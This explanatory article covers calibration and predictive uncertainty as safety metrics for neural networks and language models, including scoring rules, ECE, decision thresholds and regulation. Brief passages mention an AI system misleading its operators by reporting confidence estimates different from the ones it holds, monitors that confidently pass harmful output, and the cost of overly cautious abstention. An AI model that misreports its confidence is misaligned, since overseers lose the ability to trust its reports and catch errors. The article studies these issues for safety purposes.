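# Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty as Safety Metrics for Neural Networks, and What Happens When They Are Optimised

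## What are calibration and predictive uncertainty?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to training examples) is well calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its answers match the share that are correct, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Predictive uncertainty is a broader term for any estimate of how unsure a model is about an output, whether or not the estimate is a probability. Engineers treat both as safety metrics because people and other software use them to decide when to act on a model's output and when to check it first.

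The idea of calibration came from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers all the days on which a forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rained on 30% of those days, and if the same match holds for every other percentage. This comparison uses only forecasts and outcomes, so nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, or believe that one exists. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) apply the idea to a system that reads eye scans for retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, 80% of the scans to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease show disease. They point out that a doctor would handle a patient at 0.1% quite differently from one at 30%, but a system that reported only the likelier diagnosis would label both healthy.

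### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of an image classifier outputs one number for each class, called a logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual practice of taking that probability as the classifier's confidence.

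Softmax turns any logits into positive numbers that sum to one, but it does not ensure that predictions given a probability of 0.67 are correct two times in three. Rudner and Toner give the example of a network that reads handwritten postcodes. If someone squashes an insect on an envelope, the network still has to spread its whole probability over the ten digits, because it has no output for "none of these".

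### Confidence from a language model

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it applies softmax to choose the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. Longer answers have several token probabilities, which must be combined. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. A deeper problem is that these probabilities apply to a particular wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" can get different confidences even though they are the same answer.

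One can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Researchers call the result verbalised confidence. Kim and Kang prompt for a best guess together with a probability between 0 and 1. In the version that *Position* (2026) sets out, the model estimates its chance of getting a question right before attempting it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one hybrid, which reads the probabilities of all ten digits that could follow "0." and averages over them. This gives a finer figure than the single digit the model writes.

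The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to reduce each answer to a short canonical form, then group the answers that mean the same thing. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If seven out of ten answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7, even if they are worded differently.

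These methods can give very different figures for the same model. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the distribution the model learned and do not depend on its ability to describe that distribution. Some evidence is consistent with this. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measures expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions into confidence bins. On a multiple-choice benchmark in African languages, it reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated numbers and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal.

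Token probabilities also depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer constant and changed only that text, across five open models and four question sets. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when scored after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when scored after the original prompt. A claim about a model's confidence therefore means little unless the reader knows how that confidence was measured.

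### The definition, and a picture of it

Written out, perfect calibration is the condition

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

The left side is the probability that a prediction is correct, given that its confidence is c. This concerns only the class that the model picks. A stricter version requires the same match for the probability of every class. Most of the literature uses the weaker condition, including *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which adopts it as the more practical one.

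A reliability diagram shows how far a model departs from perfect calibration. The horizontal axis is confidence, divided into bins of, say, ten percentage points. The height of the bar above each bin is the share of predictions in that bin that are correct. A perfectly calibrated model's bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence.

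Weather forecasters had the same information in tables decades earlier. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability given. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. Plotted as a diagram, the observed frequency would rise with the forecast probability but much too slowly, and the highest forecasts would be badly overconfident.

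Guo and colleagues caution that the bars do not show how many predictions each one contains, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions. ECE accounts for this by weighting each bar's gap by the number of predictions in it, although estimating ECE accurately from limited data is harder than it looks.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have low accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are right. For example, a system that guesses at random on true-or-false questions and assigns 50% confidence to every guess is perfectly calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) observes that a model can also score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects its outputs.

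Dawid saw a related weakness in his own criterion. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but no help to anyone deciding about tomorrow. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a model with no discrimination and 1 for one with perfect discrimination. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

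In practice, a confidence measure can do better on one of the two properties and worse on the other. In Kim and Kang's experiments, verbalised confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 and an average ECE of 0.433, while token probabilities after the bare question had an AUROC of 0.568 and an ECE of 0.309. Verbalised confidence was better at picking out the wrong answers, but it was further from the true frequencies. Someone who wants to send the least certain tenth of cases to a human reviewer should therefore prefer verbalised confidence, while someone who needs to calculate the expected loss from errors has reason to prefer token probabilities.

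### Noise and ignorance

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and no amount of data will improve on a forecast of 0.5. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model hasn't learned, as when a classifier trained on scans from one hospital's equipment receives a scan from an unfamiliar machine. More data of the right kind would reduce this uncertainty.

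A single probability does not distinguish a case that is inherently uncertain from one that the training data did not settle. One way to distinguish them is to train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs. If every network gives 0.5, their agreement suggests that the case is a toss-up. If half give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the average is again 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the matter. Rudner and Toner explain that networks trained separately tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and may diverge on inputs that do not. They also warn that all the networks can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement gives a false impression of confidence.

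Uncertainty that comes from ignorance is the more worrying kind for safety, because networks misjudge it most often. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods, reports that deep networks tend to be overconfident, especially on data unlike their training data. A calibration test on familiar data will not reveal how overconfident a network is on unfamiliar data.

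### Scores that reward honest reports

Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, was trying to work out how to grade forecasters. He wrote that a badly designed grade may lead a forecaster to start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. This is an early case of what later writers call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about) to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it.

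His remedy was a score on which forecasters do best by reporting their actual beliefs. Such scores are now called proper scoring rules. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines a rule as proper if no report gives a lower expected loss than the true probability does, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one.

The Brier score, in its modern form for yes-or-no outcomes, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Suppose the event has true probability p and the forecaster reports q. The expected score is

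p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is uniquely best.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so grading by this score would train people to exaggerate.

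Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures and makes the scale run from 0 to 2. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Always forecasting the observed frequency of 0.3 would have scored 0.42, and always forecasting a plausible climate average of 0.2 would have scored 0.44. Telling the occasions apart therefore improved the score much more than getting the overall rate right would have.

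### Splitting the Brier score

That difference between getting the rate right and telling occasions apart can be made exact. Group together all the predictions with the same confidence c, and let f be the fraction of them that came true. The algebra above, with f in place of p and c in place of q, gives the group's average score as (c − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, yields

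Brier score = calibration term + refinement term.

The calibration term is the average of (c − f)², and is zero when every confidence matches its frequency. The refinement term is the average of f(1 − f), and is small when the predictions within each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which means the model has separated the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the calibration gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The calibration term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the refinement term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which add up to a Brier score of 0.25. Scoring each answer directly gives the same result. The 70 right answers add 0.01 each and the 30 wrong ones add 0.81 each, for a total of 25, or 0.25 per answer.

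The table compares this model with three others that give the same 100 answers. The last two divide the questions into 60 easier ones, of which they answer 54 correctly, and 40 harder ones, of which they answer 16 correctly.

| Confidence given | Average gap | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on everything | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
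| 0.7 on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on the easier 60, 0.4 on the harder 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 on the easier 60, 0.8 on the harder 40 | 0.214 | 0.069 | 0.150 | 0.219 | 0.79 |

All the models are 70% accurate. The second and third are both perfectly calibrated, but only the third helps in deciding which answers to check. The fourth has the largest calibration gap, but it would still be more useful for this than the second.

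Calibration is much the easier of the two terms to achieve. In the second row, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 was enough. Foster and Hart's earlier *Calibeating* (2022) argues that the calibration score should not be used to test expertise, because a forecaster can always make it arbitrarily small, and that skill shows in the refinement score instead. The claim rests on a 1998 theorem of Foster and Vohra, which Foster and Hart describe as surprising. It shows that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the outcomes, and so without any knowledge of the subject.

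The same split into calibration and refinement works for every proper scoring rule. Any decision made under uncertainty generates such a rule, in which the score is the loss from taking the action that looked best according to the forecast. Foster and Hart prove that a procedure whose forecasts are calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under all bounded proper rules. Refinement does not carry over. They construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts whose ranking under the Brier score reverses under another proper rule, so which of two calibrated forecasters is better can depend on what the forecasts are used for.

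### Neural networks since 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues later showed that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On most of the image and text datasets they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

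They linked the problem to greater depth and width, to a training technique called batch normalisation, and to weaker use of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but did not claim to have shown that these were causes. Their explanation of the mechanism is still persuasive. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which is a proper scoring rule. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce that loss further only by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. On CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the loss on test data rose, so the network became more accurate while its probabilities got worse. As Minderer and colleagues note, a proper rule guarantees calibration only at its minimum and with unlimited data. Real training does not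 meet either condition.

The repair that worked best was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

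Later work has not found that networks grow steadily more overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found that the most recent, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters that ResNets use), were highly accurate and among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that an even newer generation was underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate on the large ImageNet benchmark and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer that was 81.8% accurate.

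Nakkiran and colleagues found that base language models, which have learned only to predict text, are well calibrated on question-answering when confidence is measured by how often their sampled answers agree. Instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning, which turns a base model into an assistant, systematically broke that calibration. Having the model reason step by step before answering also broke it.

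## Why is calibrated confidence treated as a safety measure?

A network that does a difficult task will sometimes be wrong, and its developers cannot list in advance the inputs on which it will fail. The harm an error does depends largely on whether somebody catches it. A doctor who looks again at a misread eye scan can correct it in a few minutes, but if the reading goes straight into the patient's record, the patient may miss treatment that would have saved their sight. Rechecking every output would defeat the purpose of using the network, so there has to be a way to pick out the cases to check, refuse or pass to a person. Confidence is the natural choice because the network produces it for every case before anyone knows the right answer. But if confidence is also high on wrong answers, those errors go through unchecked.

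Rudner and Toner describe the hope that a system can be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. Their examples are a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside each answer and a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. For either to work, the system's confidence must drop when it cannot perform well, and a person or fallback must then take over safely.

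### When to act, check or abstain

A simple model shows how confidence enters the decision. Suppose that a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses L, and abstention (declining to answer or act, or passing the case to a person) scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of acting is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is greater than zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

When a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 at L = 3 and 0.99 at L = 99.

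Now suppose L = 3 and a model reports 0.9 confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its confidence is above the threshold of 0.75, so it acts. Its reported confidence implies an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 per case, but the true expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Over 100 cases it gains 70 and loses 90, so abstaining would have been better. A calibrated model would have abstained because it would have reported 0.7, which is below the threshold.

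In this rule the model supplies p and the user supplies L, so a quiz game and a pharmacy could use the same model with different thresholds. This flexibility is much of the appeal of a calibrated probability over a plain answer or refusal. Some tests now state L in the instructions, and some software lets an AI agent act only above a set confidence.

The rule also shows how much of the benefit comes from calibration. The table gives the results at L = 3 for the four models compared earlier, each of which answers 70 of 100 questions correctly.

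| Confidence given | Answers acted on | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on everything | 100 | −20 |
| 0.7 on everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on the easier 60, 0.4 on the harder 40 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.99 on the easier 60, 0.8 on the harder 40 | 100 | −20 |

Calibration alone prevents losses only by stopping the model from answering at all. Gaining 36 also requires discrimination. The model in the last row discriminates just as well but loses 20, because its confidence of 0.8 on the harder questions is above the threshold of 0.75. Someone with enough marked answers could notice this and raise the threshold to 0.9, which would recover the full 36. Calibration therefore matters most where nobody can tune the threshold, either because L changes from case to case or because there are no marked answers from the setting where the model is used.

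Human review adds a third option. Suppose it subtracts c from the score and catches every error, so that a wrong answer scores 0 instead of −L. The expected score with review is then p − c. Review beats abstaining when p is above c, and it beats acting unchecked when p is below 1 − c/L. With L = 3 and c = 0.15, the user should discard answers below 0.15, review those between 0.15 and 0.95, and accept the rest. Even a perfect reviewer would miss an error reported with 0.96 confidence, because the user would accept that answer without review.

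### Who has made it a safety goal

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), an influential research agenda, divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and placed calibration under monitoring. Its argument concerned control as well as error rates, because people who cannot tell when to trust a system and when to override it may defer to it unduly and "cede too much control". The paper proposed that models convey their domain of competence (the inputs they can handle), attach calibrated confidence to whole sentences and paragraphs, and make conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance of one event if another occurs and 25% if it does not. It already identified calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge.

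In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author compared calibrating a model to calibrating the dials in a chemical plant. Operators who learn that a dial is unreliable stop looking at it, and then miss an important warning. The pair also argued that calibrated components are easier to combine into a larger system, and that an operator can multiply a calibrated probability by a loss to estimate risk.

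The post also argues that calibration research carries little risk of speeding up AI capabilities, since many methods adjust a finished model's probabilities without changing its accuracy. It advises safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main summary of calibration, because that score mixes calibration with accuracy. It recommends measures such as ECE and RMS calibration error (the same gap squared, averaged and square-rooted, so that large gaps count for more), which are much less correlated with accuracy. The drawback is that a measure that leaves out everything related to capability also leaves out discrimination, which produced the whole positive gain in the table above.

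Policy researchers and engineers have made similar arguments. *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, a summary of Rudner and Toner's brief from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says that "Models are likely to be safer if they can appropriately express uncertainty." It argues that people would be less likely to over-rely on such models, and that the models would take fewer harmful actions in unusual circumstances. Houben and colleagues, most of whom worked for car makers, their suppliers or applied research institutes, are more guarded. They treat uncertainty estimation as one "safety mechanism" among many, alongside outlier detection, robust training and formal verification. They conclude that the safety case for a complex system will usually need several mechanisms, since most address a single weakness.

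Calibration has since become part of published safety rankings. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a Risk Index that averages six tests of leading models. One measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The other five cover dangerous biology questions, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, lying under pressure, strategic deception and harmful actions in text games.

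Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and also lists their RMS calibration error. When the exam first appeared, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By late 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second and third models had nearly equal accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how far a user should trust their stated confidence, and a ranking by accuracy does not show this difference.

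### What standards and laws require

Standards bodies have begun to write standards for quantifying uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), from the German standards institute DIN, defines terms, surveys methods and sets out guidance and requirements for their use. A consortium wrote it, and compliance is voluntary.

An international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, has been a registered project since August 2024. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, calls uncertainty quantification "one of the building blocks of general safety of AI". It argues that training data often cannot cover the whole domain in which a system will work, so a good uncertainty estimate helps to monitor the system in use. It lists nine related standards, published or in preparation, on topics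 including functional safety, robustness, transparency and risk management, and says that none covers uncertainty quantification in detail.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use (Article 15(3), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.3*). The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page refers to the expected level of "performance metrics". Neither passage mentions calibration or uncertainty. The Act's list of requirements for these systems, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the consolidated text of July 2026, includes risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, but has no heading for uncertainty.

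A provider could declare a calibration error as one of its metrics, but Article 15(3) does not require it to. Suppose it declares only an accuracy of 94%. The hospital that buys the system learns that about six readings in a hundred will be wrong, but not whether those six will come with a confidence of 0.55 or 0.99. The Act also requires human oversight, and a person overseeing hundreds of readings a day needs to know whether the wrong ones will come with low or high confidence.

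AI companies address uncertainty in documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names calibration as one part of honesty. A company can adopt these aims without publishing any calibration figures. Of all these documents, only the voluntary standards cover uncertainty estimates in any detail, and the binding provisions let providers decide whether to report them.

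### Intent and severity

A model's calibration does not depend on its goals. A system that plans frauds could be perfectly calibrated about its chances of success, which would help it choose victims. A system trying to mislead its operators could have accurate estimates but report different ones. Hendrycks's post includes this objection in its list of criticisms: the research helps operators and inspectors but "does not directly reduce inherent hazards", meaning those that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals.

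The dial comparison is a fair but limited reply. A pressure gauge does not make a chemical less toxic, but a plant still needs one to run safely. The reply works only if other safeguards deal with the chemical, which is why Houben and colleagues ask for several mechanisms. It does little to justify averaging calibration with unrelated hazards. If all six tests in the Risk Index count equally on the same scale, a 30-point improvement in calibration offsets a 30-point increase in the tendency to answer dangerous biology questions.

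The post does suggest one way uncertainty might bear on a system's goals. Many moral questions remain open, so a model that stands in for human values should be uncertain about them. Another system optimising against that model would then be less likely to pursue something dubious to the extreme. This may be good design, but it is hard to see how anyone could test the model's calibration, because there is no record of moral outcomes, as there is of rainfall, to show how often a 70% judgement was right.

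Safety engineers define risk by both the probability of a harmful event and the severity of its consequences, but calibration addresses only the probability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that AI safety tests generally neglect severity. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 166 relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions. Anthropic's constitution lists the probability of harm as one consideration alongside its severity, its reversibility and the number of people affected.

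Calibration is an average, so it can fail in the cases where errors are most serious, even if the decision rule accounts for severity through L and the user raises the threshold for those cases. Imagine a model that gives 1,000 answers at 0.99 confidence, of which 990 are right. It is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that its ten errors fall on the only ten cases in which an error does 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold for those cases is 50/51, or about 0.98, so the model acts on all ten. Setting L correctly did not help, because the true probability of a right answer in that group was zero. The user would need to know that the model is calibrated among the serious cases specifically, and these may be too few to test.

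### Is underconfidence safer?

ECE gives the same score, 0.2, to a model that reports 0.9 confidence and is right 70% of the time and to one that reports 0.7 and is right 90% of the time. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues argue in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that the first is more dangerous. If a classifier has to decide whether an aircraft can safely land, they would prefer a correct answer with low confidence to a wrong answer with high confidence.

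They took the idea from target tracking, which estimates the position of a moving object from noisy measurements. A tracker that underestimates its own uncertainty gives too much weight to its earlier calculations and too little to each new measurement, so its estimate can drift away from the target. Their metric carries this asymmetry over to classifiers. For a yes-or-no question it is the average of

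(p − x) × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and x is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Positive values indicate overconfidence and negative values underconfidence. The model that reports 0.9 and is right 70% of the time scores 0.44, while the one that reports 0.7 and is right 90% of the time scores −0.17. The same gap therefore counts about two and a half times as much when it lies on the overconfident side.

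The metric can miss calibration errors. A model that always reports 0.5 scores zero whatever the outcomes, and overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others because the two errors have opposite signs.

A test that Scale ran in April 2025 shows the asymmetry in real models. On a set of easy maths problems, OpenAI's o3 was right 96.7% of the time but gave an average confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. The older o1 was right 96.4% of the time with an average confidence of 100%, and its calibration error was 4%, a sixth of o3's. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 50 and abstaining scores 0. A model with o1's accuracy that always reports 100% confidence will answer every question and lose an average of 0.84 points per question, whereas one that always reports 84% will abstain every time and lose nothing.

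Underconfidence can also lose more than overconfidence. At L = 3, the model that reports 0.7 and is right 90% of the time abstains, giving up 0.6 per case, three times what the overconfident model loses. Sumler and colleagues describe underconfidence as over-cautious and inefficient, and Rudner and Toner note that a system which constantly doubts what it could handle well is not very useful. Anthropic tells its models never to treat an unhelpful response as "automatically safe". In some settings abstaining carries its own risk, because a car in the fast lane must keep making decisions and an aircraft low on fuel must land.

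Too much caution can also be a safety problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that anomaly detectors need a low rate of false alarms, because operators who hear too many suffer alarm fatigue. Similarly, if a model flagged nearly every case for review, reviewers would learn to approve cases without checking them properly, including those where the model's uncertainty was justified. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence when abstaining does little harm and people still take the warnings seriously.

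### Neglected, crowded or too easy

People who work on uncertainty sometimes complain that AI safety researchers focus on deception, misuse and dangerous capabilities and say little about uncertainty. The review by Yu and colleagues gives this complaint some support. Of the 210 benchmarks it covered, 170 tested risks that researchers already understood, using triggers fixed in advance. Only five tested dangers that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but mostly absent from safety testing, such as distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use).

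Hendrycks's post reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On a three-point scale, it gives calibration and related work two for importance and only one for neglectedness, because many people already study it. Anomaly detection gets three and two, respectively. The two views are compatible, since calibration can be widely studied in machine learning but still rare in tests of whether a model is safe. The post makes exceptions for calibration against an adversary, which it calls highly neglected, and for newer forms of output such as conditional forecasts.

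The complaint has more force when it concerns monitors, the models that developers increasingly use to check whether another model's output is harmful or deceptive. Like any other classifier, a monitor can be overconfident on unfamiliar input. If it confidently labels a harmful output "safe", the error will go unchecked for the same reason that a confident misdiagnosis does.

If a model is always overconfident by the same amount, the error is easy to correct as long as the model keeps receiving the kind of data on which the overconfidence was measured. Anyone can subtract that amount, and temperature scaling does something close to this with a single number. Some people therefore think the problem is too easy to deserve much attention. As an example of data that change, Rudner and Toner describe a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then sent to Boston in winter. Engineers who expect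 the snow can collect data and prepare for it. If nobody foresaw the change, there is no data from which to work out a new correction, and no mathematical guarantee that the old one still applies.

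## How is calibration error measured, and how accurate is the measurement?

A single answer is either right or wrong, so testers can't tell from one outcome whether a confidence of 70% was well calibrated. They have to compare confidence with accuracy across groups of answers. Every measure of calibration error therefore depends on how the tester forms the groups and whether each group has enough answers for a reliable estimate of accuracy.

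### Computing ECE

To compute ECE, a tester runs the model on questions with known answers, and records the confidence of each answer and whether it was right. The tester then sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually 10 to 20 bins of equal width. Each bin b has an average confidence, conf(b), and an accuracy, acc(b). Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give the formula as

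ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the bins. The table works through an example with 100 answers and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 (underconfident) | 0.010 |
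| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 (overconfident) | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 (overconfident) | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.100.

The RMS calibration error of the same answers is

√(0.2 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.15²) = 0.112.

This is higher than the ECE because squaring gives more weight to the largest gap. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, use the squared form in their experiments because extremely poorly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. Maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, is the largest gap alone, which is 0.15 here. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, suggests that it may suit safety-critical uses, where the worst case matters, but warns that on a small test set it depends heavily on where the bin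 boundaries fall.

A one-sided version counts only the overconfident bins. In the example it is 0.015 + 0.075 = 0.090, and the remaining 0.010 of the ECE is underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true calibration error always splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The overconfident part is more useful when wrong answers do much more harm than abstentions. But used alone, it would give a perfect score to a model that was underconfident about everything.

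### What binning hides

If the tester had put all 100 answers into one bin, the average confidence would be 0.81 and the accuracy 0.73, so the ECE would be 0.08 instead of 0.10. The underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel some of the overconfidence in the other two. Merging bins can never raise ECE on a given set of answers, and it often lowers it.

Nixon and colleagues built an extreme case in which the ECE depends heavily on the number of bins. A model gives 450 answers at 0.52 confidence, all wrong, and 550 answers at 0.58, all correct. With ten equal bins, all 1,000 answers fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55. The ECE is 0.003, which looks nearly perfect. With 15 equal bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups, and the ECE becomes 0.465.

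More bins reduce this cancellation but leave fewer answers in each bin. The problem is worse for neural networks because their confidences tend to cluster near 1. Nixon and colleagues note that one or two of the usual bins typically contribute most of the ECE, while others are almost empty. Equal-mass bins avoid this by each holding the same number of answers. However, where answers are sparse, a bin may have to cover a wide range of confidence, and different errors can then cancel inside it.

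ECE also checks only the probability of the model's top answer. A skin classifier might give a patient an 80% probability of a harmless mole, 19% of an infection and 1% of cancer. If 80% of such patients have harmless moles, the classifier's ECE for them is zero, even if 10% have cancer, ten times the stated risk. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy would care more about the probability of cancer than the probability of a harmless mole.

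Class-wise ECE addresses this by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no forecast, computing an ECE for each, and averaging over the classes. Nixon and colleagues call this static calibration error, or adaptive calibration error when the bins are equal-mass. When there are many classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero, and their tiny gaps dominate the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, but in the skin example a slightly higher threshold would remove the cancer forecast. Lane makes a related complaint about ECE in general. If a model gives many events a probability of 0.001 and they happen 1% of the time, its forecast is too low by a factor of ten, yet the gap is only 0.009.

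### Bias from small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model will almost always have a measured ECE above zero. If a bin holds 20 of its answers at 80% confidence, 16 will be right on average, but chance will often make it 14 or 18, and either result gives a gap of 0.10. ECE uses the absolute gap, so results above and below 80% both add to the error instead of cancelling.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. If the true gap is zero and the measured accuracy has standard error σ, the average absolute gap is about

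σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 20 answers at 80% accuracy, it is √(0.16/20) = 0.089, so the average gap is about 0.07. For 2,000 answers, it is 0.0089 and the average gap is about 0.007, so a hundred times as much data reduces the bias by a factor of ten.

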